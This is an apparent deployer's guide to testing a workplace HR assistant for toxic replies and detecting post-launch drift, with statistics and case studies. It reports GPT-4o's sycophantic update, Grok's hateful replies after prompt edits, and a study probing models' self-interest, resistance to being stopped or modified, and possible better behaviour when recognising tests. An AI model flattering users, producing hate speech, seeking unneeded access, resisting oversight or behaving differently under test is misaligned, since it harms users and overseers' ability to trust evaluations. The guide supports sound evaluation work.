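For one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the overall result 92.5% of the time. Agreement was 98.7% with the randomness setting (temperature) at zero and 90.3% at the highest value tested. Larsen recommends one run at zero, three at a low setting and more at higher ones. Results varied most for requests for copyrighted text, and the study did not test large commercial models, so replies to abusive requests at work may vary less than they did in these tests.

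Rare failures take many more runs to detect. If a prompt produces a toxic reply 5% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one toxic reply in five runs is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. It takes 59 runs to raise that chance to 95%. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) used 100 answers per prompt to measure toxicity, because the model OLMo gave toxic replies only 0.6% of the time in the sample.

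A sensible compromise is to run every prompt five times and the most sensitive ones at least 20 times, with the settings staff will use. A prompt should fail if any run produces a severe violation, because a majority vote would miss the occasional insult that the test is meant to catch.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the assistant passes 300 tests without a single toxic reply. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation gives an upper limit. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

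(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

This is called the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The exact calculation requires 299 clean tests for a limit of 1% and about 2,995 for 0.1%. The last column of the table below applies the limit to the 500-person pilot, assuming half of its 10,000 monthly messages are replies.

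| Clean tests | 95% upper limit | Toxic replies a month that the result cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 250 |
| 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |

The upper limit on the failure rate should be calculated separately for each kind of test. If only 50 of the 300 tests are long conversations and none fail, the limit for long conversations is 6%. A single failure in all 300 tests raises the overall limit to about 1.6%. After fixing the cause, the team should retest with new prompts, because the fix may work only for the prompt that failed.

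Repeated or nearly identical prompts do not count as independent tests. If 60 prompts run five times each give 300 clean replies, the true limit is between 1% and 5%, depending on how alike the replies to each prompt are. Kaur's rough correction for groups of similar prompts is to divide the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 300 tests count as about 158 independent ones, and the limit rises to 1.9%.

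The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. A test with no failures on misuse prompts puts a limit on failures in ordinary HR work only if there is reason to think that ordinary work is safer. That assumption is often reasonable, but the approval record should state it next to the number.

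### Checking an AI judge against people

One person labelling 25 replies an hour would need 120 hours to label 3,000, so many teams use an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. The judge's mistakes affect the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to measure those mistakes on a sample that people have also labelled, and how to correct the total for them.

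*SARSteer* (2025) provides suitable numbers from tests of AI models that process audio. People labelled 500 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 | 186 |

The judge agreed with people on 90.8% of the answers (kappa 0.81). Almost all of its errors were false alarms. It wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe answers (13.7%), often because of their topic, and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones (1.6%).

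If a judge with these error rates flagged 15% of the pilot's replies, the corrected estimate would be

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

= (0.15 − 0.137) ÷ (1 − 0.137 − 0.016) = 0.015, or 1.5%.

The judge's false alarms would account for nine-tenths of the apparent problem. The correction is uncertain because the false-alarm rate was estimated from only 314 answers and could easily be 4 points higher or lower. The true share of harmful replies could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 6%. When harm is rare, it is better to have people read every reply the judge flags, plus a random sample of the rest. A judge that misses very few harmful replies is useful for this even if it raises many false alarms.

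In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, estimating the corrected share to within 5 percentage points takes about 200 human-labelled answers. The sample should include plenty of both harmful and acceptable answers, since each kind is used to measure a different error. It should also cover every language in the pilot. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at spotting explicit harm such as violence than unsafe financial advice, and that they often changed their verdicts when an answer was translated or reworded.

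The team should repeat the check whenever it changes the judge or the assistant's model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge makes the same errors on two different models, because this can lead to a confident conclusion that the wrong model is better. It recommends reporting the judge's error rates and the size of the human-labelled sample alongside any result.

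### A documented test at a bank

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by a Singapore government agency, launched its Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to be in use or heading towards use, and an outside firm had to test it as a whole. One participant, the Singapore bank UOB, had an internal chatbot that uses companies' public reports to answer questions. Selected staff could already use the chatbot, so the test took place during limited use rather than before any launch.

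The AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI chatbot* (2025) describes how the consultancy PwC tested a copy of a bank's internal chatbot in a separate environment. PwC chose ten companies and used their public reports to write reference answers, which the bank reviewed. It then entered questions by hand, repeating them to see whether the answers changed. For answers that involved reasoning, software split the text into separate statements, and an AI judge checked whether the source documents contradicted them. The work took PwC about 520 hours and the bank about 80, while the cost of running the models was negligible.

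PwC did not test the chatbot for toxicity, which is defensible for a tool that reads financial reports but would not be for one that reads grievances. It rated accuracy, consistency and completeness as high risks, and bias as a low-to-medium risk because staff review every answer before using it. The case study gives no scores. PwC had to use imitation questions because the bank's real prompts were confidential, and it describes the results as only a proxy for the chatbot's performance in use.

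PwC's work for the British bank Virgin Money came closer to a toxicity test. *Testing the untestable*, PwC's own account of the work, reports that the two companies tested a generative AI tool for staff for errors, bias and toxicity, using both an AI judge and specialist human testers. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, reports that the organisers of the Singapore pilot also concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. A company that tests its own assistant can at least avoid PwC's main difficulty in Singapore by using real prompts from its staff.

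## Why an assistant's behaviour changes after launch

A pilot can pass its tests in March and fail the same tests in May, even though nobody at the company has changed it. One reason, as Badagi and colleagues point out, is that the provider may have updated the model without telling customers. The deployer, its staff and whoever runs the filter can also change how the assistant behaves.

| What changes | How it may show | Who can see the change itself |
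|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the model under the same name | A shift in tone, length or readiness to refuse, for everyone | Provider, and the deployer if the provider announces it |
| The provider retires a version | Requests fail, or a newer model answers them | Both, if somebody at the deployer reads the notice |
| The provider changes its serving software, the programs that run the model | Odd or poor answers for some people, some of the time | Provider |
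| The deployer edits the system prompt | A sudden change, sometimes on unrelated subjects | Deployer |
| The deployer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on its own examples) | Better house style, perhaps with weaker refusals | Deployer |
| The deployer adds documents | A change only in answers that draw on them | Deployer |
| Staff find new uses | Kinds of question that nobody tested | Deployer, if it may read the logs |
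| Somebody updates the filter | More or fewer flags, although the replies are no different | Whoever runs the filter |

If the assistant is a finished product, its seller may also write the instructions, and then the deployer may not see those edits either.

### An update under the same name

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness during its first year in ChatGPT without changing the model's name. The company had to withdraw an update that it began releasing on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

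By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, so detection took about three days. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the company had far more feedback to learn from than a pilot with 500 users will have.

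The fault came from training. OpenAI scores a model's practice answers on several measures and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The April update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main measure that had limited flattery.

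OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. No test before release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. It had not announced the update in advance, but has since promised to announce even subtle ones and to let behaviour problems block a release.

Users' ratings helped cause the problem here and were also part of the evidence for release, so a rise in thumbs-up ratings during a pilot does not prove that nothing is wrong. A toxicity filter would probably not have helped either, because a reply can be harmful without containing an insult, as when an assistant tells an angry employee that he is right about his manager and should say so today.

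*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's behaviour in long conversations can change in two months. The researchers took 14 opening messages, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and the early signs of mania, and had another AI model play the user for 20 turns. Graders checked each reply for four good behaviours, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and four bad ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and scored each instance from one to three according to its strength.

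The team ran its tests in early October 2025 through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's. It compared the results with those from Spiral-Bench, an existing benchmark that had tested the same API names on the same 14 openings in mid-August. GPT-5 graded both sets of results.

In August, GPT-5's chat model showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By October, it showed more good than bad. Human graders gave its October replies an average of 5.05 points each for good behaviour and 1.95 for bad. GPT-4o hardly changed between the two dates.

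The GPT-5 change was an improvement, but a deployer's August test results would have been out of date by October, and the next change could make the model worse. Fourteen conversations with a simulated user are a small sample, and their topics had little to do with office work. The team also used "gpt-5-chat-latest", an API name that OpenAI describes as pointing to whatever version ChatGPT currently uses, while most business customers use other names. The result is a strong warning against building a pilot on a name whose underlying model can change, but much weaker evidence about models in general.

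Kirgis and colleagues also compared the API with the ChatGPT website. In October, GPT-4o scored 12.70 for bad behaviour through the API and 7.40 on the website. A company whose staff use a chat window should repeat its tests there, even if automated tests through the API are cheaper.

Researchers were already worried about such changes in 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of GPT-4 and reported large differences. Their study is now mainly of historical interest. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the versions were explicitly different, so the comparison did not show a provider changing a model while keeping its name the same.

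Critics also objected that part of the measured change was in the format of the answers, not in the model's ability. For example, a test that runs a model's code exactly as written will fail correct code if a new version puts formatting marks around it. Similarly, in a pilot, software that counts refusals by looking for "I can't help with that" would report a collapse in safety if the model began to write "I'd rather not". Somebody should read a sample of the replies before anyone acts on the figure.

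### Faults in the software that runs the model

A provider can change a model's answers without changing the model itself. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in August and September 2025 that made Claude's answers worse.

On 5 August, Anthropic's software began sending some Sonnet 4 requests, about 0.8% at first, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company shared work among its servers made this fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. By then two more faults had appeared. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other could make a model discard the most probable next fragment of its reply.

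Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault. On 4 September it fixed the fault that misdirected requests, and between 2 and 12 September it withdrew the changes behind the other two faults. The fix for misdirected requests reached all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud by 16 September, but had not fully reached Amazon's when the company published its account.

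Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not reported. A pilot team without permission to read its logs would have the same difficulty. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service and build better tools for following up complaints.

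In the 500-person pilot, misrouting 0.8% of 5,000 monthly questions would affect 40 answers, or about two each working day. These would be concentrated among some employees, because follow-up questions tended to go to the same wrong server. One or two employees might complain repeatedly while their colleagues saw nothing unusual, so it could easily look as if those employees were using the assistant badly.

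The effects also depended on which platform customers used to reach the model. The misdirected requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's service but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and the stray characters appeared on neither. Customers could follow the later stages in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its public status page. A pilot team should subscribe to its provider's notices and check which platforms each one covers.

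These faults produced poor and garbled answers, but Anthropic mentions no abusive ones, so the case is better evidence of how long a fault can go unnoticed than of toxicity. Other changes may be deliberate. Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes across 189 API connections, and suggest that some providers might use a compressed copy of a model to save money, or a smaller model at busy times.

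### A few lines of instructions

Editing the system prompt can quickly change an assistant's behaviour without updating the model, as Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025). The best-known examples come from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody made an unauthorised edit that directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The edit also affected its answers to unrelated questions. Platformer reports that Grok answered a question about a baseball player's salary with a discussion of "white genocide" in South Africa. These replies stopped within a few hours. According to VentureBeat, xAI began to publish Grok's system prompts. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company was also adding safeguards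 to prevent employees from changing Grok without a review.

Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler, and some of its antisemitic replies were unprovoked. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by Engadget, a code update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July added a set of old instructions to Grok's input. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and began to investigate, but Grok ran with the instructions for 16 hours before xAI switched it off.

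To find the cause, xAI experimented with Grok's instructions and narrowed the problem down to three. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third was to reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result, Grok copied and reinforced hate speech already in a thread. xAI removed the old instructions, reorganised the system and said it would publish the new prompt.

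None of the three lines is an instruction to produce hate speech. "Match the tone of the document" would look harmless in a workplace system prompt but would be a bad instruction for an assistant that reads harassment complaints.

xAI's account may be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the preceding holiday weekend xAI had also edited its published instructions, telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed. Deliberate edits certainly had some effect. The Decoder describes tests by *The New York Times* in which Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July, although it still leaned left on social topics such as abortion.

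The safeguards that xAI announced in May did not prevent the July episode, in which the instructions arrived through a code update. A model may receive more than the approved system prompt on file, so deployers should log its complete input as far as their privacy rules allow.

A case from spring 2026 was much milder but took longer to resolve. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's programming assistant, Claude Code, that also affected two related products.

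| Change | Effect | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March: less reasoning by default, to shorten delays | Users found it less intelligent | 7 April, after 34 days |
| 26 March: a fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions | Forgetful, repetitive work | 10 April, after 15 days |
| 16 April: a system prompt line limiting the length of replies | A 3% drop on one test | 20 April, after 4 days |

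Anthropic had tested the third change internally for several weeks and found nothing wrong. It discovered the drop only when it ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did.

Users again complained before Anthropic understood the problem. InfoQ (2026) reports that one of them, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had begun to do less research before editing code. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her analysis, but it describes similar symptoms. Many Anthropic staff had been using different builds from the public one. A pilot team makes the same mistake if it tests a developer's copy while everyone else uses the released version. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to the system prompt and to introduce riskier changes gradually.

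Customers who used the models through the API were not affected. A drawback of Microsoft's advice to begin with a finished product is that the seller can change the instructions, and the company using the product may learn of it only from complaints.

### Changes inside the company

A deployer's own edits can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Badagi and colleagues warn that a prompt change may improve 90% of cases and make the other 10% worse. Suppose the HR team adds "be warm and informal" to the prompt because the assistant's letters sound stiff. Whoever made the edit will check a few letters and like them, but perhaps nobody will check the leaving cards, where the same line could produce jokes about a colleague's age.

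Fine-tuning is harder to check because training a model in one area affects its answers in others, an effect found in earlier research cited by Chauvin and colleagues. If a company fine-tunes a model on 2,000 of its past letters to teach it the house style, the team should repeat the misuse tests and the long conversations, even if all the letters were polite and routine.

New documents affect only the answers that draw on them, so the damage can be easy to miss. If somebody connects an archive of old complaints, answers about leave may stay the same while answers about a particular manager start to repeat ten-year-old insults. The cause is fairly easy to trace if the team records when each collection was added and which documents each reply drew on.

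Staff can change what an assistant does by using it for new purposes, even if nobody alters the system. OpenAI said that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was less common a year earlier and not a primary focus then. In a pilot, managers may start drafting performance reviews with an assistant approved for questions about leave. Its answers may be no worse than before, but they now inform decisions about people, so this use belongs in the medium-risk tier and needs stricter settings. The provider has no reason to notice the change, but the deployer can find it by checking the logs or asking staff what they use the assistant for.

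Updating the filter can make an assistant seem to change when it hasn't. In the example month of 10,000 messages, an update that raised the false-alarm rate from 2% to 3% would increase false alarms from 198 to 297, and staff would reasonably say the assistant had become more difficult. A rise in the miss rate is more dangerous because the figures seem to improve. If it rose from 20% to 40%, the filter would catch 60 of the 100 harmful messages instead of 80, and the monthly report would show 20 fewer flags.

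The team can separate the two causes by keeping a few hundred labelled replies and running them through the filter again. These replies have not changed, so a clear difference in the results must come from the filter or its settings. A company that runs its own guard model decides when to update it, but one that uses a hosted filter should ask whether the supplier announces updates and lets customers stay on an older version.

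### What fixing the model version prevents

Many providers let a deployer choose a fixed version of a model, whose name is intended to refer to one particular release. OpenAI's "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" is an example. The date distinguishes it from a name such as "gpt-5-chat-latest", which can later refer to a newer release. A fixed version is nearly always better for a pilot, because the company can then approve the same model that it tested.

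A provider's promise to keep an assistant fixed usually covers only the model itself. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic has said it does not change a released model's weights, the numbers that training produces, without changing the version number. An upgrade to the company's serving software nevertheless degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours in August 2025. The system prompt, the documents, the filter and how staff use the assistant can also change while the version stays fixed.

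A stable model can still be unsafe. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o barely changed between August and October, but it was the worst performer through the API, scoring 12.70 points per reply for bad behaviour and 0.29 for good. A company that stayed with it for consistency would have kept those faults while the alternative improved.

A fixed version is also temporary. Providers retire models on timetables that their customers do not control, as Badagi and colleagues point out. The terms can differ between providers and between models, and they may change during a pilot, so the approval record should contain dated answers to these questions:

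- What is the earliest date on which the provider may retire this version, and who at the company will receive the notice?
- After that date, will requests fail, or will a newer model answer them?
- Does the provider upgrade customers automatically before then, and can the deployer switch that off?
- If the company buys the model through a cloud host, whose dates apply?

The second answer, automatic replacement, deserves the most attention because it keeps the service running with a model that the company has never tested. A failed request is inconvenient, but everybody notices it, whereas a replacement can go unnoticed. An untested model is a problem in an assistant that drafts disciplinary letters and a bigger one in an assistant that can send email.

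The model's retirement date should fall after the end of the pilot, with enough time to decide about a wider launch. Otherwise the company will have tested a model it can no longer use. If 300 clean tests have put an upper limit of 1% on toxic replies from the old version, that limit doesn't apply to the new version, even if its name is similar. The safest course is to run the full tests on the replacement while the old version is still available, and to switch only after comparing the two sets of replies.

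## Detecting drift with a fixed set of test prompts

The simplest way to notice a change in the assistant's behaviour is to keep asking it the same questions. The team needs a fixed set of test prompts, called a probe set, and a baseline, which is the recorded results from the version the company approved.

### The procedure

1. **Freeze the probe set.** The test set from before launch is a good start. Save the exact wording of every prompt, every turn of the scripted conversations and a copy of the documents that go with them.
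2. **Record every setting.** The list should cover the model version, hosting platform, system prompt, temperature, reasoning setting and filter version, as well as the AI judge and its instructions.
3. **Run the approved version twice.** Nothing has changed between the two runs, so any difference is ordinary variation.
4. **Save the baseline.** Keep the full replies, the retrieved documents and the filter's decisions as well as the pass and fail labels.
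5. **Choose the limit that will trigger an investigation.** Do this before seeing any later results.
6. **Rerun the set on a schedule and after every known change.**
7. **Compare the results prompt by prompt**, and investigate if they exceed the limit.

When the test prompts run against a frozen copy of the documents, a change in the answers points to the model, the instructions or the filter. With the live collection, the change may also come from a recently added file. Running the prompts against both distinguishes document changes from the other causes, although a small team could use the frozen copy for routine runs and the live collection once a month.

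The company should compare each later run with the approved baseline, not the previous run. If failures rise by two or three a month, no month will look very different from the one before, but after half a year the assistant may be much worse than the approved version. When the company approves a new version, it should save a new baseline and keep the old one.

A daily run is probably excessive for a small pilot. With 500 prompts, it produces 182,500 replies a year, about three times as many as the 500 staff in the running example would receive. A weekly run produces 26,000.

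### How much answers vary when nothing has changed

A model may give different answers to the same prompt even when its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent identical prompts to two models 20 or 30 times each. At temperature zero, the number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At 0.7, nearly every run produced a new answer from both models. Replacing words in the prompts with synonyms raised the figures at zero to 57% and 27%, which is a good reason to keep the exact wording of test prompts fixed.

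Nicholson counted any difference in wording, and most rewording is harmless. Larsen measured whether the verdict on a reply changed between refusal, partial answer and full answer, which is closer to what a pilot needs. Over five runs at temperature 0, between 4.9% and 12.0% of the harmful prompts received more than one verdict, depending on the model. At temperature 1, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%.

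Some of that variation came from the AI judge. For one model at temperature zero, the judge alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 prompts whose verdict changed. Across all the settings Larsen tried, verdicts changed on 32% of Llama's prompts with one judge and 27.3% with another, so a team that measures ordinary variation with one judge should not apply the result to another.

Suppose the approved version of the pilot's assistant fails 10 of 500 prompts in its first run and 9 in its second. Five of the prompts that failed in the first run pass in the second, and four that passed now fail. Nine outcomes, or 1.8%, have changed with no change to the assistant.

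### Comparing the runs prompt by prompt

Two months later the team runs the set again and finds 20 failures. The table compares this run with the first baseline run.

| | Now: pass | Now: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: pass | 476 | 14 | 490 |
| Baseline: fail | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 480 | 20 | 500 |

The 482 prompts with the same result in both runs cannot show which way the assistant has moved. The evidence is in the other 18, of which 14 are new failures and 4 are repairs. If nothing had changed, each of the 18 would have been equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact paired test, which statisticians call the exact McNemar test, calculates how often 18 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 4. There are 3,060 ways to get exactly 14 heads, 816 ways to get 15, and so on, out of 2^18 possible sequences. Doubling the total allows for an equally uneven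 split in the other direction:

p = 2 × (3,060 + 816 + 153 + 18 + 1) ÷ 262,144 = 0.03.

An unchanged assistant would produce a split this uneven about 3% of the time. The probability that the assistant is unchanged is a different figure, because it also depends on how often assistants change.

Comparing only the totals, 10 failures against 20, gives a p-value of about 0.09 on the equivalent exact test. Matching the prompts makes the test more sensitive because it removes the effect of differences in their difficulty.

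With 100 prompts and the same failure rates, failures might rise from two to four, with three new and one repaired. The p-value would then be 0.63, which is no evidence of drift. But this result wouldn't show that the model is stable, because a set that small would usually miss a doubling of the failure rate.

The coin-toss argument fails if the team deletes failed prompts from its baseline or reruns them until they pass. Some prompts will have passed or failed at approval by luck. With the failures gone, the next run can contain new failures but no repairs, so the assistant will seem to have got worse even if it hasn't changed.

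A better average can also hide prompts that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026) call these negative flips in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. In the table, the negative-flip rate is 14 ÷ 490, or 2.9%. Sheng and Lu compared five pairs of older and newer open models on one set of programming problems. The older versions solved between 43 and 125 of the problems, and the newer versions failed 10 to 17 of those.

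Sheng and Lu also found that the old model's difficulty with a prompt did not fully explain which answers would flip. A team therefore cannot safely shorten its probe set by keeping only the borderline prompts. They tested small models on exams, mathematics and code, so the flip rates are weak evidence about insults at work.

### The share of outcomes that change

Pass and fail labels can miss a change in how the assistant behaves. A refusal and a warning might both pass, for example, yet staff would notice if warnings turned into refusals. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for evaluating deployed language models, propose a simple measure of such changes:

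D = the share of requests for which the new version chooses a different type of outcome from the old one.

The types might be answering, declining, passing the request to a person and authorising an action. If the team uses only pass and fail, D in the worked example is 18 ÷ 500, or 3.6%.

Abbas and colleagues stress that a D above zero is not itself a failure, because some changes are improvements. Random variation also raises D, so the right comparison is with the 1.8% from the two baseline runs. In the example, D has doubled, but the stronger sign of trouble is that 14 of the 18 changes were for the worse.

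D cannot detect a change in content if the type of outcome stays the same. For example, a fair summary of a grievance and a summary that blames the complainant both count as answers. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the content as well. They also advise testing each update on a fresh set of prompts alongside the permanent one. The fresh set matters most when the team has been editing its system prompt to fix failures on the permanent set.

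### False alarms from repeated tests

A test at the 5% level will raise a false alarm about once every 20 runs. Daily testing would produce about 18 a year (365 × 0.05). If the team investigates only after two alarms in a row, and the tests are independent, the number falls to about one (364 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.9).

Waiting for a second alarm delays detection. If a real change has a 50% chance of triggering the test on any one day, the first alarm would take two days on average, but two in a row would take six. A team that tests weekly can avoid most of the delay by rerunning the set as soon as an alarm occurs.

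Tests that use the same baseline are not fully independent. If the baseline run scored well by chance, every later run will look a little worse, and a second alarm will be weaker evidence of drift than the calculation suggests. One remedy is to compare each new run with both baseline runs and investigate only if both comparisons exceed the limit.

False alarms increase quickly if software repeats a drift test after every new result. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) applied a common monitoring method of this kind to the scores of an unchanged AI judge. The method compared recent scores with the baseline each time a new score arrived, without adjusting for the repeated tests. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated monitoring periods on one dataset and 67% on another.

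Li used a method designed for continuous checking instead. It works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The software starts with a stake of 1, then raises it when a result suggests a change and lowers it when a result suggests no change. If nothing has changed, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone looks. A pilot with weekly runs doesn't need this, but a company that scores every live conversation probably does.

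A severe reply needs immediate action, whether or not the overall change is statistically significant. If the assistant uses a racial slur in reply to a test prompt it previously passed, somebody should investigate that day, even if the overall p-value is 0.9.

### Measuring the test before trusting it

A probe set may show no drift because it is too weak to detect it. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) treats the probe set like a laboratory scale, to be checked against known weights before use. He tested two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

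The probes covered three kinds of behaviour. One group, which Kaplan calls self-interest, tested whether a model would decline resources or access its task did not need. Another tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified, and the last contained plainly harmful requests. A separate language model labelled each reply as aligned, meaning that it matched the behaviour the developers want, or not aligned.

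Kaplan began with a null test, in which each version of a model answered every probe twice. Across 40 versions, the two sets of self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for 2 of the 40, the number expected by chance at the 5% significance level.

He then created drift of known strength by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 medical questions and answers. In some versions all the advice was correct, while in others a chosen share of it was subtly harmful. A good test should find little difference when the harmful share is small, and more as it rises.

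The self-interest and oversight groups each contained 30 questions in six wordings, making 180 probes per group. Similar prompts are not independent tests, so Kaplan's software calculated the margin of error by repeatedly drawing 30 questions at random, allowing repeats and keeping all six wordings of each question together. In some comparisons, the similarity between wordings tripled the variance, so 180 probes were worth only about 60 independent ones. Likewise, if the pilot's 14 new failures come from only three questions in several wordings, its p-value of 0.03 is far too low.

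#### What the test could detect

For Qwen with reasoning on, the self-interest questions could detect a drift of about 3 percentage points 80% of the time. For Llama, and for Qwen with reasoning off, the answers varied more, so the smallest detectable drift was between about 6.5 and 11 points. For the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points.

The smallest drift the probe set can reliably detect is 2.8 times the standard error, a measure of how much the result varies by chance. In the pilot's example, the standard error of the change in the failure rate is about 0.84 points, so the smallest detectable rise is about 2.4 points, or 12 extra failures. Halving the detectable rise would take four times as many prompts. A better judge would help much less, since the labelling model caused only 2% to 16% of the variability in Kaplan's main comparisons.

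#### What a single score concealed

In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the model trained entirely on harmful advice scored only 2.6 points lower overall than the one trained on correct advice, which was within the margin of error. Self-interest alone had worsened by about 18 points. Kaplan wrote new questions for the main experiment, partly because results picked out for being large tend to shrink when repeated. The drop on the new questions was 12 points.

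The same thing could easily happen in a pilot. Suppose an update causes 11 new failures and fixes 9 old ones. The total rises from 10 to 12, and the paired test gives p = 0.82. If nine of the new failures are in long conversations, where nothing was fixed, the same test on that group alone gives p = 0.004. The team should therefore test each kind of prompt separately. With six kinds, a limit of 0.05 for each would give about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm per run, so a limit of about 0.008 is more suitable.

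#### How reasoning masked the drift

Operators can often shorten or switch off a model's reasoning to save time. The table shows how far Qwen's self-interest score fell below that of the version trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Drop with reasoning on (points) | Drop with reasoning off (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
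| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

At 75%, a test with reasoning on would have passed a model that had changed a great deal. The effect also appeared in the medical advice itself, where that version gave harmful answers to 2% of new questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off. Even a few short paragraphs of reasoning, about 256 tokens, hid roughly four-fifths of the drift in self-interest.

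Kaplan isn't sure why. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Reasoning may also let the original safety training take effect again. In either case, the protection disappears when someone turns reasoning off. A pilot team should test the setting that staff use, and also test with reasoning off if any part of the service can run that way. A provider that reduces the default amount of reasoning, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, could expose an existing problem.

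#### How far the results apply

Both models were small, and Kaplan deliberately caused the drift. He did not test closed commercial models, provider updates or workplace insults, so his exact figures do not apply to a pilot. His probes also looked like tests. He found no sign that this affected the results, but a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it could pass any set of probes even after drifting.

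Fine-tuning on correct medical advice reduced refusals of harmful requests by 19 points for Llama and by 31 points for Qwen with reasoning off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and the set of harmful requests was small, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

A pilot team can test whether its probe set detects drift by introducing a known fault, without training a model. In a test copy of the assistant, it can add a bad instruction, such as "match the tone of the document", and run the probe set. If the results barely change, the set needs more prompts that involve abusive documents.

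### Tracking the model's probabilities

Running hundreds of prompts and judging the replies takes effort. Chauvin and colleagues devised a check that takes much less effort and doesn't involve reading replies. It uses the log probabilities that some services return for each fragment of text a model writes, usually covering the 5 to 20 most likely choices. A change to the model nearly always shifts these numbers slightly, even for a prompt unrelated to the change.

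The method sends the single letter "x", asks for one fragment in reply and records the log probabilities. It repeats this several times, then does the same on a later date. The numbers fluctuate between identical requests, partly because servers process different users' requests together, so the method compares averages:

S = the average, over all the fragments seen, of the absolute difference between the earlier and later mean log probabilities.

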